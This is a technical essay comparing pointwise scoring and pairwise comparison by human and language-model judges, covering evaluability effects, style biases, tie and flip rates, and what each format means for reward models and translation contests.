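He asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware at a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had 31 intact pieces and was strictly better. Some students saw only one of the sets and others saw both, and all of them said how much they would pay:

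| What students saw | Larger set, some pieces broken | Smaller set, all intact |
|---|---|---|
| One set | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Both sets | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Hsee's explanation, the *evaluability hypothesis*, is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 31 pieces is a lot for a set of dinnerware, but they know that broken saucers are bad. Someone who sees only one set therefore judges it by whether any pieces are broken, while someone who sees both can tell at once which has more usable pieces.

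An earlier experiment of his shows the same pattern when each option has a real advantage. One job candidate had written 70 programs in a special computer language and had a grade average of 2.5 out of 5, while another had written 10 programs and averaged 4.9. People who judged the candidates separately offered more to the one with better grades, because they couldn't tell whether 10 or 70 programs was a lot.

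Noise can't explain why people priced the worse dinnerware set $9.44 higher on average. Random errors would cancel out in the averages, and careless answers that ignored the contents of the set would bring the two averages closer together.

Responses from a language model have both kinds of attribute. A typo or a rude sentence is easy to judge alone. It is much harder to judge whether an answer covers enough of the causes of a fault, unless another answer mentions one it missed. Scores may therefore give surface flaws too much weight and completeness too little. The effect should be weaker for experts, since Hsee expects people in the ice cream trade could value a serving without comparing it with the size of its cup. It may also be weaker for judges who have seen a few reference responses.

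### An assertive tone and model judges

Hsee's students judged better when they saw both options, but a comparison may draw a model judge's attention to something irrelevant. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) argues that comparisons amplify model judges' biases. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested how an irrelevant feature affects scores and comparisons in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025).

They used four open models as judges, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. Each judge compared pairs of MT-Bench responses in both orders, and also scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the losing response in a different style, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any mistakes. The table shows how often the rewritten response became the winner:

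| Style added to the losing response | Flipped, by scores | Flipped, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy and complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering and agreeable | 9.7% | 34.9% |

All four judges showed a similar gap. But three very different styles produced almost the same flip rates, which suggests that some of the flips came from the rewriting itself. A capable model may improve a weak response while making it more assertive, or a close verdict may change after any edit. Comparing each rewrite with a neutral rewrite instead of the original would separate these effects from the effect of style.

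Tripathi and colleagues also built 400 prompts with formatting rules that code could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only the formatting. Both the original response and its restyled version followed every rule, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave the two responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. When they compared the responses directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although they were allowed to.

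### How much of the gap comes from coarse scores

A seven-point scale could produce many of these ties by itself. Suppose an assertive tone raises a judge's opinion of a response by 0.2 points in both formats. If opinions are spread evenly between whole numbers, rounding would give both versions the same score 80% of the time, while a judge comparing them directly could notice the difference every time. Scores would therefore tie far more often than comparisons, even though tone counts equally in both. Tripathi and colleagues describe weighting scores by their probability, but exact ties this common are plausible only if the scores were whole or rounded numbers.

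Another experiment is harder to explain this way. The two larger judges saw a response that followed all three formatting rules and another that broke one, two or three of them. They identified the better response with both scores and comparisons. When the rule-breaking response had an assertive tone, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of scores hardly changed.

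If scores reflect a broken rule but barely change with tone, the broken rule must matter more to the judge than the tone. A judge with the same opinions in both formats would still pick the response that follows the rules in a comparison. The comparisons were accurate before the tone changed, so general noise doesn't explain the later errors. Putting the responses side by side seems to have made these judges give tone more weight.

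Those judges are now old, and the task had a single criterion. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows with GPT-5 that ties can also hide real differences. On 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses, GPT-5 gave tied scores 59.8% of the time but declared a tie only 3.9% of the time when it compared the responses directly. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

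In 3,662 of the pairs, the scores tied but the reference labels marked one response as better. When GPT-5 compared those pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for the smallest differences in quality to 94.1% for the largest. Ties were mostly correct in Tripathi and colleagues' matched pairs, but here they hid differences that the judge could detect. A high rate of ties is therefore a sign of a careful judge only if the responses are equal.

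When two responses are very close in quality, the judge's pick may be mostly noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the average gap between two responses' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither model's scores differed significantly between the responses. Both models still picked winners when they had to compare, and often changed their pick when asked again. Repeating the comparison in both orders helps to tell this noise from a bias toward a style, which would make the judge keep picking the same style.

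### Loudness, wording and emotion in speech

The closest recent test of single attributes uses speech instead of text. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied six judges of speech quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five of the judges could compare two clips.

When the researchers made a clip 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else, all five judges favored the louder version in pairwise comparisons, with win rates from 54% to 62% (counting ties as half a win). Their scores showed much less of a preference. One judge gave both versions identical scores, and the differences in the Gemini models' scores weren't significant. Since the preference is slight, the scores could easily have been too coarse to reflect it.

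Rounding is a less likely explanation for the effect of wording. Huo and colleagues took 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one more richly worded, and turned them into audio with text-to-speech systems. The judges picked the richer version 71% of the time on average, but they did not consistently score it higher. Rounding can hide a small difference in a single pair, but rounding errors should mostly cancel out in an average over 149 pairs.

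Padding the concise clip with silence or repeating its words didn't make it win, so length wasn't the cause. People who heard a sample of the pairs picked the richer version only 55% of the time, which could be chance. But people shared the judges' bias toward louder clips, picking them 61% of the time, so agreement with people doesn't prove that a preference reflects quality.

The speaker's emotion affected judgments in both formats. When speakers read the same sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, the emotion significantly changed the scores given by four of the five judges tested this way. An attribute's influence doesn't always depend on the format, so a developer has to test each attribute that matters.

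### A check on one attribute at a time

A researcher could run such a test on text by making four versions of each of a few hundred responses: a neutral rewrite, one with an assertive tone, one that misses an instruction, and one with both changes. Flip rates and score changes have different units and can't be compared directly, so the test measures the effect of tone relative to the effect of the missed instruction.

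The judge should score each version alone, which for a model judge means a new conversation every time. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) treats a list of outcomes in a single prompt as joint evaluation, even though the prompt includes an instruction to consider each one independently. Human judges should each see only one version of a response, because they may remember the others.

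The judge then compares each changed version with the neutral rewrite, in both orders and with ties allowed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that the response shown first had an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, and as much as 25 for one system. Averaging the results from the two orders largely removes this bias, but repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't.

Suppose the results are:

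| Change to the neutral rewrite | Change in mean score | Win rate against the neutral rewrite | Log-odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | +0.2 | 73% | +1.0 |
| One missed instruction | −1.0 | 12% | −2.0 |

Tone has 0.2 times the weight of the missed instruction in the scores and 0.5 times in the comparisons, so its relative weight is two and a half times as large when the judge compares. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a noisier judge would shrink both log-odds by the same factor, so the relative weight of tone in the comparisons would still be 0.5.

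Averaging over many responses also reduces rounding error. If tone adds 0.2 points, it will raise about one whole-number score in five by a full point, and the mean will still rise by 0.2. A cap on the scale can distort the ratio, though, so the responses shouldn't already score near the top.

The version with both changes gives a simpler test. If its mean score is lower than the neutral rewrite's but it wins most comparisons against that rewrite, the two formats rank the pair in opposite orders, and ordinary noise can't explain the reversal. If it loses in both formats, tone may still have a different weight in each, but it doesn't outweigh a missed instruction in either.

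The test for missed instructions also catches judges that pass the test for tone only because they call everything a tie. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which studies responses decorated with citations, separates two kinds of tie. A tie between equally good responses shows that the judge has resisted the decoration, while a tie between responses of moderately different quality shows that it can no longer tell them apart.

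### Which answer to believe

The check shows that the format matters, but it doesn't show which format is right. Tripathi and colleagues could say that the scores were better because code had established which responses followed the rules. By the same standard, the comparisons were better in the dinnerware study, because they favored the set with 31 intact pieces over the set with 24.

For matters of taste, there may be no such standard. Hsee argues that comparisons often fit the objective quality of the options better, while separate judgments often predict better how people will experience them. He imagines a novelist who asks a critic to choose between two versions of a book. The critic may pick one even though readers, who will see only one version, would enjoy the other more. Someone who asks a chatbot a question also usually sees only one answer. But if that answer leaves out a warning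 about a drug, the user may be satisfied and still worse off, and a comparison with a fuller answer is more likely to reveal the omission.

People don't always make their answers consistent when asked to reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and pressed them to make their choices and prices consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter showed how they could lose their winnings through repeated trades, and two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they really felt about the bets.

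## Measuring whether two formats give the same ordering

A developer can test whether scores and comparisons order responses differently by having the same judges assess the same responses in both formats and counting the disagreements. The count is easy to misread because judges can contradict their own earlier judgments even when the format stays the same, and because a tie in one format and a winner in the other is a much weaker conflict than opposite winners.

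### A test in five steps

1. Take prompts and responses from the system that will use the scorer, with as many responses per prompt as it will choose from.
2. Have the same judges assess every response in both formats. Half of them should start with each format, and a model judge should start a new conversation for every judgment.
3. Repeat each format on the same responses, in a new order.
4. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, record whether the formats name the same winner, both call a tie, differ because only one calls a tie, or name opposite winners.
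5. Break the results down by how far apart the responses are in quality, and check how often both formats put the same response first.

The repeats in step 3 show how much disagreement to expect from noise. Suppose a judge picks A over B in 80% of comparisons and gives A the higher score 60% of the time, with no ties. One comparison and one pair of scores will give different winners 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the time. But two comparisons will give different winners 32% of the time, and two pairs of scores 48% of the time. The average of these is 40%, so the change of format accounts for only 4 of the 44 percentage points.

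In general, if A wins with probability p in one format and q in the other, then

disagreement between formats − average disagreement within formats = (p − q)².

With ties as a third outcome, the right-hand side becomes half the sum of the squared differences in the chances of a win, a tie and a loss. The developer averages this excess over all pairs.

An excess above zero shows that the format affects the answers, but not that it changes the ordering. If one format picks A 80% of the time and the other picks it 60% of the time, the excess is 4 points and both formats favor A. Rates of 60% and 40% also give an excess of 4 points, but the formats then favor opposite responses. To find reversals, the developer has to compare which response wins most often in each format after enough repeats.

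The developer should estimate the quality gaps in step 5 from separate judgments from those used to count disagreements. Otherwise, if a judge scores a poor response too high by chance, that mistake can create both a reversal and an apparently large gap. The developer can, for example, estimate the gaps from half of the repeats and count disagreements in the other half.

### What a 59% disagreement rate contains

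Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early test of this kind on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time. Crowd workers rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and others compared the same responses in 500 pairs. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of results:

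| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first wins | Comparison: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The formats give the same result in 40.6% of pairs. Most disagreements involve a tie. In 45.0% of pairs, one format results in a tie and the other gives a winner, while the two give opposite winners in only 14.2%.

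The reversal rate is higher when we exclude ties. Both formats produce a winner in 41.5% of pairs (about 208), and the winners differ in 34% of these, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 41%.

Bansal and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 42,000 pairs. Its judgments in the two formats agreed on 42.0% of pairs, slightly more than people's did. But it gave more ties than people, and when it picked a winner in both formats, it picked opposite ones 38% of the time, slightly more often than people did. Whether it looks more consistent than people therefore depends on which rate is used.

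The human ratings tied in 43% of the pairs that were ties in the comparisons, and in 40% of the pairs that had a winner. If ties meant that two responses were equally good, the two formats should tie on the same pairs much more often. Some ties probably come from the procedure. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people, they averaged three ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both become 5. The comparison form, by contrast, had an instruction to use the "equal" option sparingly.

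### How much of it was noise?

The study has no repeated judgments by the same people. The closest baseline is the agreement between a fourth person's comparison and the majority of the other three, which was 62.7%, counting cases where only one side called a tie as half agreement. Counted the same way, the two formats agreed 63.1% of the time: they fully agreed in 40.6% of cases, and only one gave a tie in another 45.0%. Changing the format therefore altered the verdict about as much as replacing the majority verdict of three people with that of a fourth person.

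These results don't rule out an effect of format. A panel of three is steadier than one person, so two panels using the same format should agree more than 62.7% of the time, and the shortfall would be a format effect of unknown size. Half credit also makes agreement look high, since unrelated ratings and comparisons with the same shares of ties and wins would still have scored 56%. Thirteen people did the ratings and 13 others did the comparisons, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the people.

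Bansal and colleagues collected written explanations for some pairs, and these suggest that the format changed what people looked for. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Both responses broke some of the rules. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the second response. One of the two said it managed "to make a riddle out of it", while the first was "kind of boring". The people who rated each response on its own gave the first one 4, 4 and 5. They gave the second 2, 1 and 2, and listed the rules it broke.

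In another experiment, people or models saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different result from the separate ratings. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so the disagreement can't come from asking for a number in one format and a choice in the other. Seeing the responses together may have changed the ratings, but repeating the separate ratings would also have produced some disagreement, and nobody measured how much.

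The reversals were somewhat more common among close pairs. The ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points in pairs with the same winner in both formats, and 1.28 points in pairs with opposite winners. One person's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average, so a different rater could have eliminated many of these gaps.

### Does each format favor its own scorer?

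Bansal and colleagues then trained one scorer on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, each scorer picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. People judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in both formats. The table shows how many percentage points each scorer added to Alpaca's win rate:

| How people judged the picks | Scorer trained on ratings | Scorer trained on comparisons |
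|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each way of judging favored the scorer trained in the same format, by 5.9 points for comparisons and 0.7 for ratings. The 0.7-point advantage is far too small to distinguish from chance with 553 prompts. A developer who trained a scorer on comparisons would report a gain of 11 points if they tested it with comparisons, but 4 if they tested it with ratings.

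The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo is the judge. With scorers built on a different model, RoBERTa-Large, the ratings scorer did better under GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings (47.7% to 42.0%), and the comparison scorer did better under its comparisons (47.3% to 43.9%). This is less surprising because GPT-3.5-Turbo also supplied the training labels, and a scorer trained to predict a judge's ratings should do well when the same judge gives the ratings.

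The different orderings seem to come from the labels themselves rather than the training loss. Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs and trained on them with the same log loss as the comparisons. The scorer trained on ratings still came out ahead when judged by ratings, 46% to 42%, and the scorer trained on comparisons still came out ahead when judged by comparisons, 47.3% to 45%.

### When breaking ties looks like agreement

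*TrustJudge*, from September 2025, measures the same problem in model judges with a *conflict ratio*. A judge scores each response from 1 to 5 and compares each pair of responses in both display orders. If the two verdicts differ, the comparison counts as a tie. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which the scores and the comparison give different results. As in the 59% figure, a tie in one format and a winner in the other count as much as a reversal.

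With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the ratio on 10,800 pairs was 23.3%. Using probability-weighted scores reduced it to 17.1%. It fell to 17.9% when the researchers instead had the judge score on a 100-point scale and converted the scores back to five points. The two changes together reduced it to 14.9%.

The conflict ratio can fall even when the number of reversals rises. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs, the scores tie but the comparison has a winner, and in another 5, the two formats give opposite winners. The conflict ratio is 25%. If we break the 20 ties by flipping coins, about half will match the comparison, so the ratio falls to about 15%, but the number of reversals rises from 5 to about 15.

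The new scores were closer than the old ones to human-checked scores in 52% of cases on the five-point scale and 55% on the 100-point scale, where chance would give 50%. Accuracy therefore improved only slightly, even though the conflict ratio fell by more than a third. Counting ties and reversals separately would show how much of that fall was real agreement.

Nearly continuous scores also need a rule for ties, since the difference between 4.31 and 4.32 hardly reflects a different judgment. *TrustJudge* lets the user set a tolerance within which two scores count as equal, and recommends a small one. Developers should fix the tolerance before the test, because otherwise they could choose the one that makes the formats agree most.

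### Cycles and contradictory ties

*TrustJudge* also repairs the comparisons by adding up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both display orders and picking the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better and B 20% when A comes first, but A 35% and B 55% when B comes first. The two verdicts differ, so the original method declares a tie. The repaired method picks A, because A's total is 1.05 and B's is 0.75.

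To test consistency, the researchers took sets of four or five responses and counted the sets with at least one contradiction:

| Judge | Conflict ratio, before and after | Contradictions in sets of five, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

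Some of these contradictions are cycles, but most involve ties. For example, A may beat B and B may beat C while A and C tie, or A may tie with B and B with C while A and C don't tie. Only a true cycle rules out every consistent order, and it makes a fitted ordering depend on the choice of pairs. Contradictory ties can come from a judge who can't notice small differences but can notice their sum, as with the cups of coffee.

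Larger sets of responses also produce higher figures. Five responses form ten groups of three, and one contradictory group makes the whole set count as contradictory. Llama-3.1-70B's 15.2% could therefore come from as few as 1.5% of the groups of three. A test for cycles should report true cycles separately, as a share of groups of three.

### How many repeats a verdict needs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* provides the kind of baseline that the earlier tests lacked. Its two model judges picked winners between responses they scored almost equally. The *flip rate*, the share of 50 repeated comparisons of a pair that differ from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%, so two separate comparisons of the same pair would disagree roughly a fifth of the time.

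The instability varied widely across questions. One judge never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 questions, and the other never changed its verdict on 10. Each judge's flip rate was above 20% on 8 questions, and one question reached 56%. A rate above 50% was possible because a tie was a third option. A developer who knows only the average flip rate can't tell whether a particular reversal between formats is more than noise.

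A single comparison matched the majority verdict from all 50 repeats about 87% of the time. Reaching 90% took three comparisons on average, and reaching 95% took eleven. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 comparisons, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. Starting with a few repeats for every pair and adding more only where the verdicts vary takes fewer comparisons than repeating every pair many times.

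Making the judge less random reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But a consistent verdict can still depend on something arbitrary, such as how the instructions are worded. When the researcher reworded them without changing their meaning, the majority winner changed in 5 of 20 cases.

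This affects any comparison of formats, because asking for a score instead of a choice always means rewording the instructions. A fairer baseline would include two wordings of the same format. If rewording the comparison changes the winner as often as switching to scores does, the format isn't the main cause of the changes. The 5 in 20 figure comes from only ten questions, two judges from one company and pairs that were close by design, so other judges and tasks need their own baseline.

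### Which disagreements change the ranking

Disagreement about close pairs often matters little. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses differ in score by Δ, the log-likelihoods of the two possible outcomes differ by |Δ|. With a gap of 0.1, the better response wins 52% of the time and a flipped verdict changes the log-likelihood by only 0.1, compared with 95% and 3 for a gap of 3. Flips on close pairs also tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

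Two judges can agree with people on the same share of single pairs but differ in how well they recover the human ranking. In a simulation, all the judges agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs, but those whose errors fell mostly on distant pairs recovered the human ranking much less well than those whose errors were spread evenly over close and distant pairs.

They then had six small models compare texts in both display orders. One set was 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. The table shows how often four of the models gave the same verdict in both orders, and how well their final ranking correlated with the teachers':

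| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Most distant quarter | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs when the two texts were shown in the opposite order, but it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which changed its verdict on 22%. Whenever Gemma's verdict changed, it had picked the text shown first both times, so the pair counted as a tie and the ranking came from the remaining pairs.

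Across all six models and a second set of student essays, consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for close pairs, and neither was statistically significant. With only 12 data points from six models, however, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. True cycles made up 0.0% of groups of three for every judge on both sets.

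A reversal between two responses that are far apart in quality therefore deserves much more attention than one between near-equals. This argument assumes that flips between near-equals are random. If one format always favors the longer of two close responses, its errors all favor length, and a language model trained on the scores can learn to write longer answers. The argument also concerns a ranking of 200 widely varying texts. When a strong model writes eight similar answers to one prompt, nearly all the pairs may be close, and Brocai and Becker expect such pairs to matter more as models improve.

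### Why the comparison has to stay within a prompt

An overall correlation between two formats can be high even when they disagree about every choice the system has to make between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one format gives the two responses to an easy prompt 8 and 9, and the two responses to a hard prompt 2 and 3. The other format reverses each pair, giving 9 and 8 on the easy prompt and 3 and 2 on the hard one. The correlation over all four responses is 0.95 because both formats give higher scores on the easy prompt, even though they put the responses to each prompt in opposite orders.

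Landesberg found a milder case of this in GPT-5's scores for 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after he subtracted each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, and those differences don't help to choose among responses to the same prompt.

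He measures the result of the choice with *recovery*:

(quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks).

If four responses are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average. A judge whose picks average 0.78 recovers about a quarter of the possible gain over random picking. GPT-5 recovered 21% and picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

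Easy cases can hide this weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four responses apart. A test of two formats should leave out bad responses that the system would never produce, because almost any format will rank them last.

Without reference labels, two formats can be compared by how often they put the same response first and how similarly they order each prompt's responses. *Kendall's tau* measures how similar two orderings are. It is the number of response pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If two orderings of four responses disagree on one of the six pairs, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Landesberg uses a version that adjusts for ties. Averages should be taken over prompts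 and reported with tie rates, because a format that ties its top responses leaves the choice between them to chance.

Whether comparisons or scores give better recovery also depends on the number of responses per prompt. With two responses, replacing scores with direct comparisons raised GPT-5's recovery from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the pairs were very easy. With four responses, each compared with every other, recovery was lower with comparisons than with scores, at 12% versus 26% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 69% versus 80% for GPT-5 on 40. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery was higher with comparisons, at 51% versus 21%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

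These results are not entirely consistent, and the last test of GPT-5 is small. The same judge's scores recovered 21% of the gain in one test and 80% in another, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for a new system. A developer who will choose among eight responses should run the test with eight responses.

### Machine translation: two formats, or two kinds of judge?

WMT, a yearly machine translation conference with a contest between systems, has at different times asked people to rank translations, score them one at a time and mark their errors. The contest orders systems rather than single responses. Averaging over many sentences removes most of the noise, so a lasting change in that ordering after a switch in format would be good evidence that the format affected it.

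Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, argue that any score or ranking of translations rests on an implicit search for errors, so judges should mark the errors explicitly. They used *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), which sorts errors into a hierarchy of types and is in effect a rubric made of deductions. Suppose judges deduct 5 points for a serious error and 1 for a minor one. A fluent translation that leaves out the word "not" then loses 5 points, while a clumsy one with three small slips loses 3 and ranks higher. Someone who reads quickly and gives an overall score may overlook the omission and prefer the fluent translation.

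The study collected expert error annotations for more than 100,000 segments of human translation and strong machine translation from WMT 2020, from English to German and from Chinese to English. Crowd workers' evaluations correlated only weakly with the expert annotations, and some automatic measures correlated better. The expert annotations also clearly separated human translations from machine translations, which weakened earlier claims that machine translation had become as good as human translation.

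Professionals had replaced crowd workers when the format changed, so Freitag and colleagues collected ratings on a seven-point scale from both groups. The professionals' ratings are the right ones to compare with the error annotations, because the difference between the two groups on the same scale reflects expertise.

Error annotation also seems to be more consistent than scoring. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between MQM raters of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, significantly higher than for the scoring methods. Higher agreement makes an ordering more repeatable, but experts can agree about errors that readers don't mind.

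Recent machine translation contests can't show whether the format changes the order of the systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professionals used Error Span Annotation for most language pairs and MQM for two others. In Error Span Annotation, they mark the faulty stretch of text and label the error minor or major. Each language pair had only one format, so a difference between the two groups could come from the languages. Comparing one year with the next doesn't help either, because the systems and texts change, and WMT25 deliberately used harder texts.

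The 2026 contest produced far more data, but it also lacks annotations of the same translations in a second format. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyzes the released annotations, counts 102,060 items and 561,481 marked errors for 48 systems, all from Error Span Annotation. About 19% of the combinations of segment and system have more than one round of annotation, which is enough to estimate how often rounds in the same format disagree.

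Annotators may also now see competing translations together. *Pearmut* (2026) lists the WMT26 findings under a title that calls the evaluation "contrastive", and *Contrastive ESA* (2026) presents a way to evaluate several translations at once. If annotators do see them together, a system could move up or down because they compare it directly with others, as happened with the dinnerware with the broken saucers. To find out, the organizers could have the same translators annotate a few hundred documents one translation at a time and side by side, some weeks apart, and repeat each format. They could then check whether the order of systems changes more between formats than between repeated rounds of the same format.

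## Choosing a format, or combining several

When two formats order responses differently, the choice between them depends on what the scorer is for.

### What each use needs from a scorer

Suppose one scorer gives three responses to a prompt 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 1 and 10. Both lead to the same pick in best-of-n selection, but they have different effects in reinforcement learning, where developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from its original behavior. If the original model gives each response equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, the ideal trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

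| Scores | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0, 1, 10 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% |

Masters and colleagues claim that if a scorer orders responses as the utility does, optimizing either one yields the same optimal *policy* (the model's rule for choosing what to produce). The table shows that this isn't true in general. It is true for a model that can produce any response and faces no penalty, because that model will always give the top response.

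Even without a penalty, the claim can also fail if the model influences the outcome without fully determining it, as the rubric writer does in their own system. Suppose a cautious rubric always leads to the middle response, while a risky one leads to the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time. If the worst, middle and best responses score 0, 1 and 2, the cautious rubric has the higher average, 1 to 0.8. Raising the best response's score to 10 gives the risky rubric the higher average, 4 to 1.

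Skalse and colleagues study which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves it, and so does *potential shaping*. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting point. For a model that gives a single response, potential shaping adds the same constant to every score for a prompt.

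Changing the spacing between rewards can change which path has the higher total, even if the rewards stay in the same order. Without discounting, a path with three steps worth 1 each beats a path with steps worth 0, 0 and 2, by 3 to 2. If the 2 becomes a 10, the second path wins by 10 to 3.

With a penalty, the unit of the scores matters. Multiplying the scores 0, 1 and 2 by 5 raises the best response's share from 67% to 99%, the same effect as dividing the penalty by 5. Some training methods, such as *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), remove the unit. GRPO generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The relative gaps between scores still matter. The scores 0, 1 and 2 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, while 0, 1 and 10 become −0.8, −0.6 and 1.4, so training discourages the middle response only in the second case.

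Skalse and colleagues also give a general test, under which data are good enough for a use when any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result. Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model pass this test for reinforcement learning with one response per prompt. If the judge's consistency is known, these comparisons determine the reward function except for a constant for each prompt.

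Pairwise comparisons are poorly suited to filtering training data with a fixed cutoff, because the zero point of a scorer trained on them is arbitrary for each prompt (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Such a scorer might give 3 and 4 to two poor answers to one question, and −2 and −1 to two good answers to another. A cutoff at 0 would keep the poor answers and discard the good ones.

The learned gaps may also be the wrong ones to optimize, because they measure only how reliably judges prefer one response. If judges prefer a version without a typo 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6. If they often miss an error in medical advice, and so prefer the correct version only 70% of the time, the gap is 0.8. Reinforcement learning would then reward fixing the typo more than fixing the advice.

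The number of evaluations required also limits the form of the scorer. A scorer that compares two responses at a time needs 120 evaluations to compare every pair among 16 responses, or 240 to do so in both display orders, while one that scores single responses needs 16. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, therefore uses preference pairs to train a scorer that rates one output at a time.

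This saving may reduce accuracy. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a system for generating driving scenes, trained a pairwise scorer and a single-image scorer on preferences, using the same frozen image model for both. On test data, the pairwise scorer picked the preferred image 95% of the time, and the single-image scorer 91%. *CharacterFlywheel* evaluates its chat model with both kinds of scorer so that the model can't look better merely by exploiting the faults of one.

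### When a comparison is worth more than two scores

Scores seem to carry more information than comparisons, since anyone with two scores can work out which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, a site for hiring crowd workers. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Five of the tasks were:

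| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The taglines have no right answer, so their percentages measure how often people disagreed. Direct comparisons did better in all seven tasks, which suggests that people don't compare two items by scoring each one in their heads. Comparing was also faster, but the times are for whole tasks, and comparing ten photographs took only five answers if the pairs didn't overlap.

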